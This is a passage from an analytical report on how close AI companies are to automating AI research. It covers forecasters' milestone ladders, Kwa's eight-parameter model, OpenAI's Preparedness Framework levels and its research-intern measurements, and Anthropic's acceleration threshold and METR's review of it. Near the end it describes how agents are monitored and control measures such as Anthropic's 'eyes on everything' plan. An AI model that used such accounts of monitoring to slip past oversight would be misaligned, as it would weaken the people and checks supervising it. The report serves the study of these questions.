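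All the forecasters now expect a SAR to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of one before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. They give a 35% to 65% chance of a TED-AI before 2028. Their methods produce a range of dates for the SAR:

| Method | Date of the SAR |
|---|---|
| Full model, using only simulations in which AI makes progress 1.7 times faster in November 2026 | February 2027 |
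| Extending the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the shares of Anthropic's research tasks at different levels of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that employees report | Mid-2028 |

The February 2027 date is the least convincing because it comes from simulations that were very unlikely under the model. When the forecasters also required AI to have made progress 1.2 times faster in May 2026, the dates moved later. They were not confident about why the model had been wrong, and warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors.

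Their main new evidence is also hard for outsiders to check. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's figure of 80%, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. If AI caused much less of the acceleration, progress might still be fast for now, but there would be less reason to expect it to keep accelerating.

Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks much of this revision should have come months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace.

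In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues the opposite, citing data from inside OpenAI and Google that show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than METR's tests or AI 2027 would suggest. At 80% success, the length of task that AI could do at OpenAI also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts implied. This seriously weakens the case for dates based on time horizons. It matters less for the November revision, which relies mainly on the pace of progress at Anthropic. Naam largely leaves out Anthropic's data because the company has published less detail. Naam and the revision could both be right if AI's test scores are improving much faster than its performance on messy work, but then faster progress on the tests would be weak evidence that a SAR is near.

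### A model with eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and changing one of them can move its forecast for the AC from 2028 to 2049. Thomas Kwa points to this parameter, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026). He suspects that time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to settle the right value and that even rough estimates of uplift would be more informative. The AI Futures Project later came to prefer uplift, which is consistent with his criticism.

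Kwa built an alternative with eight parameters, which METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. It treats research taste and engineering as one kind of work. If AI can do a fraction *f* of research tasks, people concentrate on the rest, and each remaining task gets 1/(1 − *f*) times as much human labour. Research output is then

*R* = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ,

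where *L* is human labour, *C* is computing power, and the exponents α and ζ describe how much each contributes. Greater output improves algorithms, better algorithms and more chips raise effective compute, and higher effective compute raises *f*.

Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of research tasks in January 2026, which multiplies human labour by 1.33 to 2. He also assumed that raising that share from 50% to 73% would take between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. In the median simulation, AI can do 99% of the tasks in 2032. The date comes later if automation responds slowly to better AI or if software gets harder to improve, but it falls after 2036 only if both happen.

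Automating 99% of tasks multiplies labour by 100, but research speeds up much less because computing power contributes more than labour does. With Kwa's values for α, which run from about 0.1 to 0.35, automation alone makes research only 1.6 to 5 times faster. The model still gives 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035, mostly because of additional chips. If computing power keeps growing, then, progress can be very rapid without a taste-only singularity.

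Kwa meant several of his assumptions to be conservative. In his model, AI never automates every task, and no amount of work on the automated tasks makes up for slow human work on the others. But he also assumes that extra computing power can raise output without limit even if the workforce stays the same size, which makes automation come sooner. He spent about 15 hours on the model and doesn't put much weight on the exact date. He also doubts anyone could test the model against the past, because AI did so little AI research before 2025.

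The model has no separate measure of research taste, so it can't represent an AI that codes perfectly but chooses experiments badly. It gives a date for nearly complete automation without distinguishing the AC from the SAR, and Kwa doesn't use it to forecast the takeoff that follows.

### Cotra's 25% test

Ajeya Cotra of METR also uses a test that doesn't separate coding from research taste. She counts AI research as automated if a company could dismiss all its technical staff, leave the work to its AIs, and see its progress slow by less than 25%.

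This differs from the AI Futures Project's definitions, which compare AIs working alone with people who have no AI. In AI 2027, for example, OpenBrain's AIs working alone in June 2027 would be five times as fast as its people without AI, so OpenBrain would much rather lose its people than its AIs. But losing its people would still slow progress by 50%, so OpenBrain would fail Cotra's test.

Kwa's model never passes Cotra's test either. Even with 99% of tasks automated, research in the model stops if nobody does the remaining 1%. A company could therefore report that AI does almost all of its research while depending completely on a few people. Cotra's test would reveal that dependence, but the company could only estimate the result unless it sent its staff away for a while.

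Cotra nevertheless thinks rapid change could be close. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), a response to METR's findings at Anthropic, Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

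## OpenAI: from research intern to automated researcher

The ladders described so far come from forecasters outside the AI companies. OpenAI has set itself two shorter ones. Its safety rules define two levels of AI self-improvement and require the company to tighten security at the lower level and halt development at the higher. Its research plan aims for an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI says it has reached the lower level and the first goal, but its own data show that its agents still fail at much of the coding in AI research.

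### The High and Critical levels

The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is OpenAI's policy for models that could cause severe harm, such as thousands of deaths. Under it, OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Until version 2, dated 15 April 2025, self-improvement belonged to a broader category called model autonomy. OpenAI separated it because a rapid acceleration in AI could be hard to track and perhaps impossible to undo.

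| Level | Definition for AI self-improvement | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024 | Meet its High standard of security |
| Critical | AI research is fully automated: either a "superhuman research-scientist agent" exists, or a model causes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

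The High level is an early warning. By the time a model reaches it, OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on the safety research and security that the Critical level would require. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after its Astra model neared the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI still used High as a level of self-improvement in November.

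### What Critical implies about speed

If a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time, AI as a whole advances five times faster. In OpenAI's example, the step from its o1 model to o3 would take four weeks instead of about 20.

This differs from a progress multiplier of 5 because OpenAI counts every source of progress, including new chips, and compares the result with 2024 rather than with the same company working without AI. If software supplies half of normal progress and computing power grows at its usual rate, a fivefold overall speed-up requires a progress multiplier of 9 under the formula given earlier. That is between the multipliers AI 2027 gives for its superhuman coder (SC), 5, and its superhuman AI researcher (SAR), 25.

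OpenAI calls the superhuman scientist the "leading indicator" and the fivefold speed the "lagging" one. The order is less clear in AI 2027. OpenBrain's overall progress reaches five times normal in June 2027, about two months before it has a SAR, but the speedup would have to last several months to count as Critical. Waiting that long is risky because, at four weeks a generation, three months would bring three generations, or more than a year of progress at the 2024 pace.

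*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online essay, argues that both indicators come too late and notes that Anthropic has used a twofold threshold. It also objects that OpenAI judges its own models. In OpenAI's assessment of GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator. The essay proposes that OpenAI halt once METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, and that an independent body measure the horizon. An independent judge would help, but a two-month horizon may be impractical to measure because tests of long tasks are already becoming very expensive to build.

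The essay is right that OpenAI needs to define a "generational" improvement. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, at most 11 weeks later. If that step counts as a generation, OpenAI is already moving about twice as fast as in its 2024 example. Otherwise, the release dates are no evidence either way.

OpenAI's High threshold doesn't specify a speedup multiplier, and a model could reach it without making research much faster. In Kwa's eight-parameter model, if the assistant doubled each researcher's labour, research would be only about 1.07 to 1.27 times faster.

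### Which levels OpenAI has reached

The first models that OpenAI assessed under version 2, o3 and o4-mini, were below High in all three categories. GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's first externally released model to reach High for self-improvement (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026; Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). An internal model may have reached that level earlier, since the claim covers only external releases. OpenAI did not rate Astra Critical, and its companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, did not reach High.

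A Critical rating might not stop development for long. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity and released them anyway, with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. The framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether they are adequate, with oversight from a board committee. But the threshold has some effect. In August, after OpenAI found that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, it kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold and paused many Astra projects, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

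### The research intern

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the two dated goals in October 2025. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September 2026 that the company had met the first goal, by its own measurements. OpenAI defines an intern as an AI that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction". Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher several days.

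The definition doesn't set a required success rate or limit how much help the intern may receive. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. That is compatible with "human direction", and a human intern also needs help. But the evidence that OpenAI has an intern is weakest for tasks of a few days, the most demanding part of the definition. Those tasks are several times longer, and OpenAI's headline figures don't cover them.

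To measure success, OpenAI used an AI classifier on records of its researchers' work with agents. It sorted tasks by how long a person would probably need and counted only those whose outcome it could determine. The success rates therefore mostly cover work that is easier to check. They probably leave out many decisions that require research taste, such as whether an idea is worth a month of work, because nobody knows the right answer when the agent finishes.

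OpenAI also measured how much its researchers used agents. It counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The October figures come from a second report, published in November:

| Measure | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher's daily use, at list prices | More than $600 | $2,400 |
| Daily use at the 90th percentile | More than $7,000 | $23,000 |
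| Agents' working time, in eight-hour days | 3.1 for each day of human work | 5.7 per researcher per calendar day |

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that the typical research employee's use had already grown 124-fold between December and the September report. But an agent's working day is not equal to a person's. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach adds a full day to the total. eWeek notes that the 3.1 figure measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

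Falling demand for human help is better evidence that the agents are useful. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance declined during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main internal technical support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the traffic.

The agents still do little high-level planning. OpenAI sorted their output by Epoch AI's list of research tasks and found growth in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the total. Counting words of output exaggerates the difference, since choosing an experiment can take one sentence and programming it can take thousands of lines. Even so, OpenAI confirms that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

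### The November measurements

On 18 November OpenAI published a second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier". It gives success rates for tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In March, agents were almost 1.8 times as likely to succeed on the shorter tasks as on the longer ones. By October the ratio was only 1.3. The kind of work made a larger difference, as these figures from OpenAI and from iXBT, a Russian technology site, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), show:

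| Type of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

These differences matter because research is a chain of tasks. Suppose an experiment requires an agent to build a training environment, launch a run and monitor it. If the steps succeeded or failed independently, the agent would complete all three without help only about 8% of the time. It could still save a great deal of work for a person who corrects the first two steps. The time horizon doesn't show this pattern because it ranks tasks by length, and an agent that can watch a run for eight hours may fail at two hours of programming.

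OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate, according to the Argentine news site Infobae (2026). If researchers learned what agents do well and stopped giving them anything else, the success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same. But researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the real improvement. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating more long and high-level tasks, so the bias could go either way. Giving each new model the same set of tasks would separate improvement in the agents from changes in what researchers delegate.

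### What researchers would give up

OpenAI also asked 28 of its researchers whether they would rather have its newest internal model or a mid-career human engineer plus a 2024 model. Infobae reports that 27 chose the newest model. The question closely resembles the definition of High, and the result is good evidence that the agents are worth at least as much to these researchers as one engineer.

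That doesn't make one agent as good as an engineer, because a researcher can run many agents at once. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four at their daily peak. At October's list prices, the median researcher's use would cost about $600,000 over 250 working days, although OpenAI presumably pays less to run its own models.

In a larger survey, OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 40% of the team's staff and 30% of its computing power. These answers imply that the agents have only a modest effect on the pace of research, even though the shares are large.

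If 60% of a team with agents does as much work as the whole team without them, the agents multiply the team's labour by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. In Kwa's model, this makes research about 1.05 to 1.2 times faster. The answer about compute implies a similar speedup. Two estimates considered for AI 2027 were that a tenth of the compute would leave research at 40% or 60% of normal speed. On those estimates, a team with 70% of its compute would run at 87% to 92% of normal speed, so agents that make up for the loss speed up research by a factor of 1.08 to 1.15.

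Both figures are far below the 1.7-fold acceleration that the AI Futures Project inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic. Some of the gap could come from the survey, because people may hesitate to trade away their colleagues and a team can work from its existing plans for three months. The conversion also uses rough guesses about how much labour and compute matter. But researchers who thought that agents had nearly doubled the pace of progress should have been willing to give up much more than 30% of their compute.

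### Activity and progress

OpenAI expects progress to grow more slowly than its activity figures because some tasks are hard to automate and experiments need computing power. For example, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown significantly since 2025, so agents don't account for the whole increase.

The most direct measure of progress shows a much smaller speedup. iXBT reports that the frontier models tracked by OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is about 17% faster than Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The Critical level's fivefold speed would be roughly 70 points a year, if the index is a fair measure of progress.

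That comparison could miss a recent acceleration. The median OpenAI researcher used agents only modestly at the start of 2026, so the average includes many months when agents could not have had much effect. Models also take time to train, so a better experiment in October might not improve a released model until the following year. The index therefore rules out a large acceleration over the whole period, but not one that began in the autumn.

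### Who had the ideas

Research taste separates the coder from the researcher, so it matters who thought of the ideas behind OpenAI's latest models. OpenAI asked its researchers about GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Infobae describes the answers:

- For GPT-6 Astra, the pre-training researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea. Models helped to implement them.
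- For GPT-6.2 Astra, pre-training researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea himself or herself, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change.
- Researchers in post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after pre-training, and in safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

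This is weak evidence of a trend, since it consists of a few people's memories of two models released about two months apart. After a long conversation, people may also forget who first had an idea and give themselves or the agent too much credit. But the suggestion that made the second researcher's idea work is a contribution to research, beyond writing code on request.

Other researchers complained that the agents lack research taste and produce low-quality work that people must check closely before testing it at scale. One still expected to judge ideas better than the agents, but had no confidence that this advantage would last.

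### Between the intern and the SAR

OpenAI's rungs fit the forecasters' ladders only roughly, because the company gives no required speed or number of copies for most of them:

| OpenAI's rung | Closest place on the forecasters' ladders | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research intern | Below the automated coder (AC) | Declared reached in September |
| High | Below the AC | Declared reached for GPT-6.2 Astra |
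| Automated AI researcher | Possibly between the AC and the SAR | Goal for March 2028 |
| Critical, by fivefold speed | Between the SC and the SAR | Not declared |
| Critical, by a superhuman research scientist | About the SAR | Not declared |

The results from September and November put OpenAI below the SC. Even the AC, an easier milestone, requires replacing a company's entire coding staff, and agents that complete only a quarter of their assignments on inference code could not do that. In AI 2027's terms, OpenAI is somewhere between Agent-1 and Agent-2. Many of its researchers already manage several agents, as OpenBrain's do with Agent-2, but OpenAI's agents are much less reliable than Agent-2 at implementing experiments.

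The data also raise a problem for any ladder that puts all of coding before research taste. Codex was already improving a few research ideas while agents failed at three quarters of inference coding. If this pattern continues, AI might contribute useful judgement well before it can replace programmers, and the first AC could need little improvement to become a SAR. Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed for this by giving a 15% chance that the first SC is already a SAR or nearly one. However, suggesting a change to someone else's idea is much easier than choosing a company's research programme.

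### The goal for March 2028

OpenAI describes the automated AI researcher as a system that can work "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The system doesn't have to match the best human researcher, so OpenAI could meet this goal without building a SAR or reaching its own Critical level. As with the intern, the definition is loose, so OpenAI will find it easy to claim success and others will struggle to dispute the claim.

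A simple extrapolation happens to agree with the date. Between March and October, the ratio of successes to failures rose 2.9-fold for tasks of two to four hours and 3.6-fold for tasks of four to eight hours. If both ratios kept growing at those rates, agents would complete 90% of the tasks in each group by early 2028. But the calculation uses only two data points for each group, and Naam found that the length of task AI completes with 80% success grew slowly at OpenAI between June and October. Even agents that reliably completed a day's work would be far from running a research project that lasts months.

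The company may also choose to slow down. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. However, restrictions on a single model might have little effect. After OpenAI tightened the rules for Astra on 7 August, its reinforcement-learning teams' use of computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, but the teams offset about 85% of the decline by shifting to other models.

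## Anthropic: from the remote-only researcher test to shares of work led by Claude

Anthropic also sets levels for AI research in its safety rules. Its first threshold, like Aschenbrenner's remote worker, described a single junior researcher who does the whole job through a computer. Anthropic later based the threshold on the overall pace of AI progress, and in November 2026 it told investors that it had met the new threshold. Anthropic's figures for the share of its research done by Claude have risen much faster than the pace of that research.

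### The junior researcher

In October 2024 Anthropic defined the first threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards as models become more capable. A model would cross it if it could do the whole job of an "entry-level remote-only Researcher" at the company, or if it could dramatically speed up what the policy called "effective scaling". In March 2025 Anthropic split these conditions into two levels, each with its own safeguards. Automating the entry-level researcher's work became the lower level, and causing dramatic acceleration became the higher one.

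The term "remote-only" presumably limits the test to intellectual work, so that a model doesn't fail because it can't do physical tasks that an office researcher can, such as plugging in a server or sketching on a whiteboard. The term also presupposes that someone can do the job entirely through a computer.

The "entry-level" threshold is far below the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), but an AI could reach it before or after the automated coder (AC). The AC has to replace all of a company's coders but no other staff. A replacement for a junior researcher needs less coding skill but must also interpret results and decide what to try next.

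### A survey of sixteen employees

Judging whether a model had reached this level proved difficult. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was scoring near the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

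Eleven people chose the lowest answer, "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. Anthropic contacted the other five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for counting the missing answer as a no.

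The answers were also compatible with a great deal of risk, because sixteen people who each saw a 45% chance would have filled in the form the same way as sixteen who each saw a 1% chance. METR recommended adding a "very unlikely" option or letting people write any percentage. It also thought the wording might have encouraged reassuring answers, because employees read in the opening lines that Anthropic would use the survey to rule a higher safety level in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Only the people who gave worrying answers received follow-up messages.

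METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but relied on other evidence. METR's own tests suggested that the model wasn't capable enough, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that it had automated a scientific field.

METR's most important criticism of the junior-researcher test was that progress could become massively faster without any model passing it. Even if AI can't replace researchers, it might do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results while people choose the direction.

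### The doubling threshold

Anthropic's current policy allows for that possibility. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet the policy's threshold for automated research. A model could become able to replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff for a comparable price, which is far harder than replacing one junior employee. Alternatively, the pace of AI progress could double.

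Anthropic compares the year's pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. The second comparison ensures that a return to normal after a slow period doesn't count as an acceleration. Automation must also plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to speed up progress further. Anthropic can meet the threshold if it either observes or expects all of this.

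According to the policy, doubling progress "is not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity. By the formula given earlier, if software supplies half of normal progress, AI alone needs a progress multiplier of 3 to double the overall pace. In AI 2027, OpenBrain reaches that multiplier in January 2027, two months before it has a superhuman coder. Anthropic's doubling therefore comes early on that ladder, while a model that could replace the entire research staff would be near the SAR.

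### How Anthropic came to meet it

Estimates of the acceleration rose during the autumn. Mowshowitz gives the figure from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in which Anthropic describes the model's abilities and safety tests. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the figure for Haiku 5.5.

| Date in 2026 | Where the judgement appears | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Faster, but by less than a factor of 2 |
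| September | Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times faster |
| By early November | Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times faster |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | 1.9 times faster on benchmarks |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Anthropic's share prospectus | Threshold met |

The public version of the August report sounded more certain than the private one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe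 from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not. By November, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had probably crossed the acceleration threshold.

The last two entries in the table are compatible because the system card covers a single model, while the prospectus covers where Anthropic's research is going. The company said its decision was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to replacing the research staff, so Anthropic met the threshold through the pace of progress alone. METR's criticism of the junior-researcher test had anticipated that the pace of progress would meet the threshold before a model could replace the staff.

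Expected progress is worth counting because a benchmark shows an acceleration only after the company has done the research behind it, and Anthropic has admitted that it previously failed to notice an acceleration in time. But forecasts are much harder for outsiders to check. In the prospectus, Anthropic doesn't identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expects from them, and it redacted the forecasts that METR saw.

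Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. Zinner describes a plan called "eyes on everything", under which the company would record critical development work and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by both employees and AI systems. Anthropic also plans more demanding security research and alignment tests. OpenAI's Critical level requires a halt, but applies only at a much higher speed. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

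### How solid the figure of 1.9 is

METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure how fast the company's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company and held about 15 interviews. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

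When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Infobae adds that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. That would affect the doubling threshold, because one of its baselines is the fastest earlier period. If that period was 20% faster than METR's baseline, an acceleration of 1.9 would shrink to about 1.6.

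The index also covers only well-specified tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that progress on messier work may be slower. METR was more confident in ruling out one alternative explanation, faster growth in training compute.

Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that explaining the speed-up would help other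 companies speed up too. That is a real danger, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping the same details secret.

### What Claude does at the company

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

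In a post, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Some of the extra code is useful but less urgent. In April, for instance, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic gives the fixes as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done, so they didn't bring the next model four years closer.

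Anthropic also gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic cautions that the result depends on how inefficient the original program is, and that real training runs would speed up far less. Because people set the goal and the measure of success in advance, the test shows only that Claude is superhuman at implementing one kind of experiment, a skill that belongs to the coder rung.

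The experiment by Wen and colleagues gave Claude more freedom. Two human researchers spent about a week trying to get a strong model, supervised by a weaker one, to perform as well as it does when trained on correct answers. They closed 23% of the gap between the weaker model's performance and that level. Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. However, the method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. This failure is important because choosing small experiments that predict large ones is a major part of research taste.

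### What a fourfold gain in output would mean

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research employees how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower. By October, employees using the best internal model reported an average gain of about 12 times, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR called the October answers very weak evidence because employees gave them quickly in informal Slack polls.

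Even accurate answers wouldn't show how much faster the company as a whole is progressing. Anthropic has estimated that AI would have to raise productivity about ten times more than it had observed to double overall progress. If the observed gain was fourfold, the required gain would be about 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that making the same staff work about 5 times faster would be enough to double progress.

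The disagreement is about how much labour matters compared with chips. In a formula like Kwa's, the pace of progress is proportional to labour raised to a power α. This power is about 0.19 if doubling the pace takes 40 times the labour, and about 0.43 if it takes 5 times. The table shows what each value implies for the employees' answers.

| Self-reported gain | Pace of progress if α = 0.19 | Pace of progress if α = 0.43 |
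|---|---|---|
| 4 times, March 2026 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 times, October 2026 | 1.6 times | 2.9 times |

METR's estimate of 1.9 for the actual pace is between the two October figures. If employees overestimate their gains, as programmers did in METR's earlier trial, the higher α fits better. The comparison is rough because today's benchmark scores partly reflect research from months ago and AI did not cause all of the acceleration.

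### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement, which the speed tests leave out. It picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing, was about to follow an unproductive path. The sessions took place from January to March 2026. Anthropic gave various Claude models only the work up to that point and had them suggest a next step. Another Claude, given the outcome of the session, then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's. Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

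These figures don't show that Claude has better research taste than Anthropic's staff, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher's decision was poor. A model with the same judgement as the researcher would probably win more than half the time on those moments. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time.

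Combining the two results shows how far Mythos Preview is from matching a researcher. If it wins 64% of the time when the researcher is about to make a mistake and 20% of the time otherwise, researchers would have to make mistakes in over two thirds of their decisions for it to win more than half of them. That is very unlikely at a company making rapid progress.

The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, since both models were tested on the same moments. But with 129 cases, chance alone could move the 64% figure by about 8 points in either direction. The judge was also a Claude model and might share the preferences of the models it judged, although its verdicts on the second set show that it doesn't always favour them.

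At most, the test measures one part of research taste, the ability to avoid a dead end in an investigation already under way. The right answer becomes clear by the end of the session, but judging a decision to spend six months on a new training method takes longer. A model can still be useful without matching the researcher, if the researcher recognises its good suggestions and ignores the rest.

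Anthropic argues that progress may not depend much on rare insight. Major ideas such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and most progress comes from enlarging a system, finding what breaks and fixing it. Even without good research taste, Claude could keep speeding up the work by doing everything except setting its direction. But Anthropic also reports having far more new ideas than it can pursue. As ideas become easier to implement, choosing among them matters more, especially when the experiments compete for the same chips.

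### What "leads" means

In September 2026 Anthropic proposed a regular measure of automation. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. The first measure, called the R&D Automation Index, uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the results for August:

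| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Below AL3 | Nothing, or less than at AL3 | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | About two thirds |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | The whole task, with no human involvement | None in any area measured |

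The AL4 share had been below 1% in February. A small gain in Claude's reliability could explain such a steep rise, because many tasks may have been just below the boundary between "collaborates" and "leads" and all crossed it within a few months.

"Leads" also implies less about Claude than it would about a person. A human team leader often decides what the team works on, but at AL4 a person still provides the task. Only at AL5 would the AI identify the problem itself. Anthropic could therefore reach AL4 in all of its research and still depend on people to choose problems, which is the most important part of research taste.

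About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August, and supervision did not mean that someone watched each one. An automated monitor checks every action before an agent takes it. A second system reviews records afterwards and passes about 50 cases a week to people.

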